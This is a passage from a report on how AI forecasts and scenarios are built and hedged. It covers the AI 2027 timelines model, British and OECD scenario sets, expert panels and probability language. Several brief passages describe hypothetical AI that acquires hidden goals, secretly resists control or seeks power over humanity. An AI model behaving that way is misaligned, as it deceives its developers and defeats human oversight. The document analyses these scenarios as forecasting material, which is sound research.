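The authors ran these steps as a Monte Carlo simulation, with a range for most inputs. A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym worked through the code in June 2025 and published a critique almost as long as the write-up. The most striking objection was to the accelerating curve in the third step.

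If the first doubling takes a time *T*, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third takes 0.81*T*, and *n* doublings together take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds ten times *T*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. After that date the formula stops giving meaningful values, and for 2030 it gives a time horizon with an imaginary component.

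The limit depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10%. The table shows that the starting point and the target hardly matter. It leaves out the fourth and fifth steps and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Target | Months at a steady doubling time | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
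| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Lifland's target is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's. This difference adds more than two years to the forecast on the steady curve, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve. On the accelerating curve, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds, too short a time to do anything useful, would reach Jurkovic's target only 15 months later than one that started at 15 minutes. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because the runs with steady doubling took so much longer.

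### The critique and the reply

A curve that becomes infinite isn't automatically wrong. The authors needed it only up to the target, and then switched to another method. They also had an argument for this general kind of curve. An AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling allows. But this argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, or whether it is 10% per doubling.

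The physicist found the support for the 10% weak. AI 2027 had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. This matches the 10%, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. But the suggestion is an intuition, and the opposite intuition is at least as plausible, because AI systems learn from examples and the internet has many tutorials for an afternoon's coding but few complete records of a year-long project.

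The authors had also argued that progress would accelerate because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if the delay is shrinking, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower progress, not faster. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The physicist also complained that the authors had given no range for the 10%, although it was one of the numbers that most affected the model's results. Cotra's model had the same weakness. The fifth step added to the problem by speeding up even the curve labelled "exponential". Both main versions of the forecast therefore assumed acceleration, and the authors had done little to check either against past data.

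Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found some real mistakes and unclear passages, most of which they would fix, and they paid its author $500. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. Their defence is reasonable up to a point, because flaws in a model don't rule out an early date and "serious possibility" is a modest claim. But the supplement's probability curves looked precise, which gave readers some reason to think the curves were based on more evidence than they were.

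Lifland's revised version in June 2025 already allowed the 10% to vary. In December the group replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model. The new model gave later dates for full coding automation than the original, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. It can also represent a slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, but it doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design.

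A forecast is easier to revise than a published story, and AI 2027 has kept its title while its authors' dates have changed. Their dates moved later over the course of 2025. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier, after estimating that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

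### Grading the 2025 predictions

A large advantage of a dated story is that people can check it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 meant that events had moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 meant half as fast.

Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. AI 2027 came out 21 months before the beginning of 2027, when the story's rapid acceleration starts. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the acceleration starts at the end of 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they used the new model to adjust the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

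The 65% depends on how the authors combined the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which they consider a poor guide to how capable AI will be, so they averaged within categories first. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The acceleration would start in spring 2027 at 84% and in spring 2028 at 58%. The authors reported both sets of figures and explained their choice.

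They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. AI agents that could book a trip or order a meal had appeared but struggled to find many users, as in the story, while coding agents had become a large business. In the story, OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors judged the real lead among American companies to be two months at most. Some of the successes meant little. For example, the authors admitted that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

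The grading also covers only the early, less dramatic part of the story. Anyone who expected steady progress in 2025 could have made many of the same predictions without believing that AI would automate its own development two years later. The story's ending depends on whether the AI has the goals its makers intended, but one reader of the results pointed out that nobody can yet grade the statements about this because researchers have no reliable way to measure it.

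Even so, few long reports on AI have been checked this way within a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had hoped for such a check. They also argued that writing out a full sequence of events makes authors notice connections they would otherwise miss, much as armies learn from war games about conflicts that may never happen.

### Five futures for British officials

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, needed scenarios that people could use to test policies. It wrote its first set quickly, for the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and published it in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the office's procedure, which makes it harder for authors to write only the future they expect.

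1. Through desk research and workshops, the team identified 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.
2. It gave each of the five two extreme outcomes for 2030. Capability could mean systems that only respond to requests, or an early form of AGI that sets its own goals. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
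3. It compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13, and the team kept five that seemed diverse and interesting enough.
5. The team wrote a full story for each, bringing back the detail that the two-way choices had removed.

The third step, called morphological analysis, required the team to consider only 40 pairs of outcomes. Deciding that two outcomes can't occur together eliminates eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each have gone either way. A handful of these decisions can therefore remove most of the combinations, so anyone reviewing a scenario set should ask to see the decisions.

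More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. The fourth step was to choose a useful range of futures, so one could be included because it differed from the others, even if nobody thought it likely. The Government Office for Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. It also excluded any mostly pleasant future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require new policies. All five scenarios are difficult for this reason, so their difficulty is not evidence of how likely a bad outcome is.

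AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on a decision to race or to slow down, so readers can see what its authors think that decision would achieve. The British scenarios don't show what a policy decision would achieve, but officials can use them to test policies that the scenario writers never considered.

By 2026 the first set was out of date, and in June the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it with five rewritten scenarios. The team separated the effect on jobs from the amount of AI use, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each from 1 to 5, giving 15,625 possible combinations. The team kept many of the old themes and added one hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the set.

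| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | little economic gain, few jobs lost, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | the same | many countries compete, and misuse outpaces defence |
| Augmented Growth | as good as most people at most cognitive tasks | an economic boom in which people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | the same | heavy job losses, with profits flowing abroad |
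| Take-Off | better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | an arms race, and AI that secretly resists control |

The pairs of scenarios are the most useful feature of this set. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have similarly capable AI, but in one people keep their jobs and in the other unemployment reaches recession levels. An employment ministry can learn more from that contrast than from another argument about when AGI will arrive. Take-Off is close to the darker ending of AI 2027, with an AI that acquired hidden goals in training and a race with China that leads people to ignore the warnings. In the British version, such systems arrive from 2029.

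### Four trajectories from the OECD

The OECD's scenarios concentrate on a single uncertainty, how far AI capabilities will advance by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) describes four possibilities. It draws on published research, a review by an OECD expert group and interviews with nine specialists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It gives reasons for and against each trajectory, along with scores in nine areas such as language, creativity and robotics.

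They also extrapolated METR's time horizons to make the trajectories more concrete.

| Trajectory | Assumption about time horizons | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | growth stops at twice the 2025 level | does tasks of a few hours with a lot of human help |
| Progress Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress Continues | the doubling time stays the same | does many digital tasks that take professionals a month |
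| Progress Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

The last row uses the same kind of curve as AI 2027, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The OECD's first doubling takes seven months, so its curve becomes infinite after 70 months. But Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating once the time horizon reaches a month, because they think the measure breaks down there. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show what happens if it changes. The scenario arrives in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Readers can therefore see that the evidence doesn't determine the date. Two sentences like these in the AI 2027 supplement would have answered much of the physicist's complaint.

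In the OECD paper, the stories matter more than the curves, which were only one of several inputs. Some of the numbers in the stories were soon out of date. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI systems in 2030 succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about four hours. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's figure had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper was published. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper describes.

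The same figures are relevant to the argument over AI 2027. According to Hobbs and colleagues, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 217 minutes. Growing from that to 12 hours in six months means doubling about every three and a half months. The physicist had warned that the fast growth of 2024 and early 2025 might be a temporary bump, and on this evidence it was not. Lifland and Jurkovic were right to assume a short first doubling. But two measurements cannot show that doublings keep getting shorter, the assumption that made the starting point irrelevant.

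None of the British scenarios of 2026 has AI progress stalling, although the OECD considered a stall plausible and included it in its own set. Even at the lowest capability score in the British set, AI systems are much better than today's and write nearly all code by 2030.

### Whether a scenario needs a probability

The Government Office for Science says that judging how likely each scenario is falls outside its report's scope. Elsewhere in the report, it explains why it prefers scenarios: "Unlike risk, uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities." The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. A bet on a fair coin is a risk because it has known odds, while Open Philanthropy's guess about when transformative AI would arrive was made under uncertainty. A government planning for AI may not even know all the possible outcomes.

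The OECD's reasons for not giving probabilities are more practical. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions, so Hobbs and colleagues would have had to either invent probabilities or average those predictions.

Giving a probability to a story also raises a logical problem, because a probability needs a defined event, such as AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks by the end of 2030. The British scenarios overlap, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. Taken literally, down to details such as a market crash in 2028 or two dominant American companies in 2030, each has a probability close to zero. The same is true of AI 2027, which does not claim that events will happen exactly as written.

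A stress test can work without probabilities. If a plan for training doctors would fail in one plausible future and a small change would prevent that, the health ministry should make the change whether that future has a 10% or a 40% chance of happening.

Expensive changes are harder to judge. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion, and saves £5 billion in Transformation Economy but nothing in the other four scenarios. The programme is worth the money only if that scenario has more than a 20% chance. An official who sees five scenarios without probabilities may assume 20% each, which is the break-even point. But the number five was chosen to keep the set manageable and varied, so dividing 100% by five doesn't measure how likely each scenario is.

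Officials have to use some probability in such cases, and may not notice they are doing so. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set for its own planning, it kept three scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows, which gave those two no weight. It treated highly capable AI as given and asked how the health system would use and govern it. That may be a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it misses the slowdown that would most hurt a hospital counting on AI to replace missing staff.

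The Government Office for Science doesn't avoid likelihoods entirely in its British report either. One of its key findings is that a few large companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but in its Open Frontier scenario they don't. Readers can infer that the office thinks this scenario less likely than its opposite, but not by how much. Hobbs and colleagues are more explicit, and give planners a central expectation without a falsely precise percentage. They report that the specialists they interviewed mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all of them thought a wide range was possible.

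The quoted sentence is also too strong about data, because more evidence did reduce the uncertainty in the time between the two British scenario sets. In 2023 the low end of the capability scale was a system that only responds to requests and needs human oversight. By 2026 companies were selling agents that could do long tasks on their own, and the team raised the low end. Knight's distinction gives a government good reason to distrust precise percentages, but it doesn't show that rough ones are useless.

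Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They agreed that nobody could predict 2027 reliably, and thought this made it more important to commit to claims that people could later prove wrong. A set of scenarios is harder to prove wrong, because almost any outcome will resemble one of them. Reviewers can still check whether reality stayed inside the range, and the OECD's figure for a stall failed that check at once. But the check could not show that progress was running at 65% of the expected pace.

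When a report tells a single dated story, readers remember only one future. A government that prepared only for AI 2027 would have plans for a race with China and for an AI with hidden goals, but none for a crash in AI investment. Detail makes this problem worse, because people tend to find a story more convincing as it becomes more specific, even though it also becomes less likely.

Other authors in 2025 tried to combine the two forms or avoided both. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five stories that range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. CFG's *The future of AI* presents them as varied starting points for planning, chosen not only for plausibility. CFG charted them by the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and called the positions approximate. The stories still have dates, so someone could grade each one as the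 AI Futures Project graded its own. In The Plateau, for example, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, and attention shifts in 2027 to smaller, cheaper models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay AI as Normal Technology in the same month as AI 2027. They argued that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they offered neither a dated story nor a set of alternative scenarios. They preferred policies that make society more resilient, because these would help even if they were wrong about the pace. This approach works for a government that can find enough such policies. It is less helpful for deciding on a measure that would be useful in only one future, such as a costly emergency system for shutting down data centres.

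Someone commissioning a set of scenarios can keep that choice open by asking the writers to define each scenario with a measurable threshold. The British team nearly did this when it grouped its five scenarios into three levels of capability. If each level had a measurable threshold, a department could ask forecasters how likely AI is to reach it by 2030. The scenarios themselves could stay without probabilities for readers who only want to test a plan.

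## Stating uncertainty to funders and to governments

Scenario writers can leave out probabilities, as the British government did, but anyone who answers a question about the future has to tell readers how far to trust the answer. AI reports mostly do this in five ways. The table applies each to an invented question, whether AI will be able to do month-long professional projects by 2030.

| Hedge | Example | What the reader learns | What the reader still doesn't know |
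|---|---|---|---|
| Personal probability | "I think there is a 40% chance." | how one named person would bet | whether anyone else agrees |
| Range from a model | "In 80% of our simulations, it happens between 2028 and 2041." | what the stated assumptions imply | whether the assumptions are right |
| Calibrated word | "It is unlikely", with a published scale that defines "unlikely" as 33% or less | a rough probability that a group could agree on | where in the band the probability lies |
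| Statement of disagreement | "Experts disagree about whether it will happen." | that the question is open | how many experts hold each view |
| Evidence gap | "Nobody has tested AI on projects this long." | what research would help | what to assume in the meantime |

Readers easily mistake a model's output for its authors' opinion. Epoch's Direct Approach model resembles Cotra's but estimates the training requirement from measured trends in AI performance instead of from biology. With Epoch's default inputs, it gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, those inputs only extrapolated past trends and did not represent what Epoch's staff believed, all things considered, so it would have been wrong to report that Epoch expected transformative AI in 2036.

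A model's range can also be so wide that no single number represents it well. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he preferred to show readers the whole spread because the uncertainty covered several orders of magnitude. If a model gives equal weight to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1%. If a report gives only one of these figures, readers can't see that the author chose between them.

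The best-known calibrated words are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Scientists who disagree over whether a probability is 70% or 85% can all accept "likely". The IPCC also rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

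### The same questions in different reports

In his takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used probabilities to describe how fast AI might improve. For example, he gave a 15% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them in under a year.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) told the governments that had met at Bletchley that some experts thought AI might advance slowly, while others thought it might advance rapidly or extremely rapidly. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) said further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and that experts had little consensus on which was most likely.

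Davidson's forecast could turn out to be badly wrong. Almost nothing except a complete halt in AI progress could contradict the 2025 sentence, and the 2026 version allows for that too. These sentences are still useful to a minister who has heard from one adviser that AI has peaked and from another that superintelligence is two years away, because they show that neither adviser speaks for the field. But they don't help a finance ministry choose between preparing for a plateau and preparing for an acceleration.

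The writers included Davidson, who could publish his own estimate of 15% without anyone's agreement. But more than 100 experts contributed to that edition, and Bengio and colleagues say that the contributors differ on some points. They would have had to negotiate a number or leave it out.

The contrast is greater on the question of catastrophe. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI gave a probability for each of six premises, each one assuming that the earlier ones hold. He put 65% on it being possible and affordable by 2070 to build the kind of AI he was worried about, and 80% on strong incentives to build it. He gave 40% to the premise that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that merely look safe. He then put 65% on some of the unsafe systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% on this ending in the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% on that being an existential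 catastrophe. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He later raised the total to more than 10%. Bengio reported that experts disagreed about whether people will lose control of AI within several years. Some found it implausible, some found it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. A reader can't tell how many experts held each view.

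Think tanks use this hedge too. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about AI that does AI research, warns of "major strategic surprise" in its main takeaways, then acknowledges that experts disagree on how likely it is.

Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report sets out a scale like the IPCC's in its opening pages, its executive summary or its discussion of future capabilities, but both use words such as "likely". The 2025 edition says it is "likely feasible" for companies to keep expanding the resources they use for training, and the 2026 edition says AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Without a scale, one reader can take "likely" to mean 55% and another 95%, without either realizing they may have misunderstood.

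Adopting the IPCC's likelihood scale would not be easy. To call rapid acceleration "unlikely", the writers would have to agree that its probability is at most 33%, and some of them presumably think it is higher. The IPCC's confidence scale would suit them better, because they could report limited evidence and disagreement among experts without having to choose a probability. The 2026 edition partly does this already in passages headed "Evidence gaps". According to one of them, there is minimal empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own development. A research ministry can use such a passage to decide what to fund, but other ministries can't use it to judge what to expect before the research is finished.

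Both editions give numbers much more often for what goes into AI than for what comes out, but some of these numbers are poorly explained. The 2026 edition says at the start of its capabilities section that the computing power behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later, it projects growth of about 3,000-fold if the current trend of five times a year continues. The two figures correspond to three and five years of growth at that rate, so the writers probably counted from different years or assumed different limits, but they don't say so.

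Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year. Over four years, that range compounds to between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold, which is much more uncertainty than the yearly figures suggest. They write that progress at the upper end of the range could let developers reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030, but yearly progress of two- to threefold, at the lower end, would give roughly that result. A report that gives a yearly range should also give the total range it implies by the date readers care about.

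A signed note can be franker than an agreed text. OpenAI announced its o3 model after the 2025 edition had been written, and Bengio, the chair, added a note about the results in his own name. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He gave no probability, but he used the note to disclose something the main text could not include, that he had underestimated AI and had changed his mind.

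### Forecasts from a panel

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues brought back some of the missing numbers by reporting forecasts from studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). One forecast was the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists who have predicted other events unusually well, gave 8%.

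These two are elicited forecasts, meaning that somebody asked a panel of people for them. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

That condition is hard to meet. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year. The forecasters also had to imagine a panel of experts judging whether two models built with different algorithms were equally capable, because no single test can compare systems so far apart.

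METR and FRI then asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed when they assumed that result. The 2026 edition says only that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", which suggests that both groups had raised their estimates substantially.

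It calls the survey a pilot study but doesn't say that it had only 18 participants. With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so replacing one expert could have shifted it noticeably. METR says the experts were not representative of the field. One expert had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR also warns that participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude and that the results are only suggestive.

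The passage in the 2026 edition also leaves out the finding that matters most to a government. METR and FRI asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close when both groups assumed that AI progress would become three times faster, so they disagree more about what fast progress would do to the world than about how fast AI will improve.

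FRI also runs a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that puts questions to computer scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes its organisers' complaint that earlier surveys rarely turned opinions into numbers, which made them hard to use for policy or to evaluate later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows on its own. The paper also analysed 1.7 million words of participants' written explanations.

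An official report can include a number without anyone having to endorse it by attributing the number to a panel. "Experts gave a median of 20%" is true even if every member of the writing group thinks the answer is 2%, so no government has to object to it. Printing two groups' medians side by side also shows how much the groups disagree, which readers can't learn from the phrase "experts disagree".

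But readers can't recalculate a panel's median as they could Cotra's date. She published her inputs, so anyone who disagreed with her date could find the input responsible and change it. The median also has no single author to defend it if it turns out wrong. The writers still exercise judgement by choosing which survey to use and which of its findings to print.

Some of the forecasts in the 2026 edition are already out of date. It reports that LEAP's experts saw an even chance of AI scoring 55% on a set of FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030, but AI models had saturated even the benchmark's hardest tier by September 2026. Readers can tell that the forecast was too cautious because it included a score and a year, while "slow to extremely rapid" was too vague to check in this way.

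Elicited forecasts also depend on the exact question. LEAP's members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. After complaints on an internet forum, FRI corrected the wording in its report. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, who had checked AI 2027's timelines model, describes the error in the post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

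An earlier post in that dispute, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), argues that presentation alone can change people's answers enormously. It mentions a survey in which people saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and gave a median answer of 1 in 15 million. Officials should therefore check how a question was presented before they use an elicited number.

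### Whether governments should use such numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the main argument against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object only to governments using probabilities of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They argue that a company can act on a hunch, but a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that a reasonable sceptic could accept. They identify three ways a forecaster could justify a probability, and argue that all three fail for these risks.

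The forecaster could count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. That requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would predict almost no risk, but only because it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

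The forecaster could also calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate from physics how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no such theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention models that assume AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, a description that fits part of Bio Anchors. They find these models' assumptions far weaker than the astronomers' and add that the models do not address loss of control.

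That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Their main evidence against relying on it is a tournament that FRI ran in 2022, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. These were the answers on human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
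| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of discussion, the estimates of an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed by a factor of at least 100. Their written explanations contained much the same speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer.

A good track record doesn't settle whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. She exaggerates rare risks by up to 10,000 times, but her record would barely show it, because events that rare hardly ever come up. With a common scoring method, telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts.

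They also accept that policy can draw on forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on the economy, provided that people can later agree on whether the event happened. Most of the forecasts in the 2026 International AI Safety Report are of this kind, which may be one reason both men could take part in it. The 20% and 8% are a borderline case, because the outcome depends on what an imaginary panel would decide.

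The usual reply is that a government which refuses to use a number still has to make the decision, and so relies on a guess that nobody can inspect. Suppose a safety measure costs £2 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost £2 trillion. It is worth the money if the probability of the catastrophe is higher than

£2 billion ÷ (0.1 × £2 trillion) = 1%.

A ministry that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. If officials wrote down that lower probability, others could argue with it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor by defending probabilities as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions. A summary of the post adds that probabilities let people keep track of who has been right.

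The same example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The measure is justified at the experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so the official's decision depends on which group to believe, and the evidence can't settle that.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. This is a good objection. The essay makes a strong case against treating 3% as a measurement, but a much weaker one for any particular policy.

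Officials can still use the calculation without believing any one estimate, by working out the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile and checking whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it. If a measure is worthwhile even at 0.01%, they don't need to choose between estimates of 3% and 0.38%. If it is worthwhile only at 1% or above, they should say openly that they are making a judgement and whose view it relies on.

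### Whether readers notice the hedge

All of this assumes that people read hedges and understand them. AI 2027 is a discouraging example, because everybody saw the year in the title, while the hedge was in a footnote. When the scenario was published, the footnote explained that the authors' median dates for AGI were somewhat later than the scenario, which was closer to their mode. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028.

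Vice President J. D. Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When its authors' new model gave later dates at the end of the year, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The dates had moved later, but the change looked larger than it was to readers who compared the new medians with the year in the title. The authors had already added a more prominent note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been later.

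AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* also misreported FRI's corrected figure. It told readers that experts put "23% odds" on rapid progress, a misreading that FRI had removed from its own report. Good Judgment has accused FRI of separating claims from their caveats too. When FRI announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used human forecasts collected once, in 2024, and that FRI acknowledged the comparison's limits only deep in a social media thread. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but readers can check for themselves where FRI put the caveat.

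Even when readers notice a verbal hedge, they can misjudge the odds it is meant to convey. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same phrase for a superhuman coder by 2027, and their readers had no better way of knowing what it meant.

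Readers can misjudge probability words even when a report publishes a scale defining them. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one expressed. The answers were mostly closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" sounded less certain and "very unlikely" less improbable, even to volunteers who had the IPCC's table of definitions. Their views on climate change also affected the numbers they chose. People came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". A later study in 24 countries found the same advantage. These experiments tested isolated sentences about climate, so a minister reading about AI may respond differently, but putting the range next to the word takes an author almost no effort.

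Critics of Bio Anchors argued that a forecast needing so many caveats should not have been published. Despite the caveats, Cotra's median of around 2050 became the standard summary of her work. Her admission about algorithmic progress was more useful than a general warning that the report might contain errors, because it identified a specific number that readers could adjust, and that number turned out to be wrong. If she had kept the report private, Open Philanthropy could still have used the forecast, but outsiders could not have questioned that number.

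The most useful caveats are short enough to be quoted with the claim. The forecast in the 2026 International AI Safety Report could have read: "In a small pilot survey, eight AI forecasters gave a median 20% chance, and ten superforecasters 8%, that six years' worth of AI progress would fit into two years before 2029." This version is no longer than the original, and a journalist who copied it would also have copied the size of the survey and the deadline.

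## Getting the report reviewed by outsiders

An author can write caveats only about weaknesses they already know of, so someone outside the team has to read the draft to find the others. The value of this review depends on who chose the reviewers, how much they saw, whether anyone else can read their comments, and who decides what to change. Makers of AI reports have arranged outside review in four main ways.

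### Open Philanthropy's published reviews

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thanked 22 people for their input on earlier stages of the project, at least six of whom were his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to formally review the draft. Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, agreed to have their comments published. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith added some replies to the published comments and decided what to change in the report.

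The reviewers gave their own probabilities for his six premises, and a group of superforecasters later did the same. The third column leaves out answers that were unclear or combined several premises.

| Premise (each assumes the earlier ones) | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build and afford the kind of AI he worries about | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
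| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
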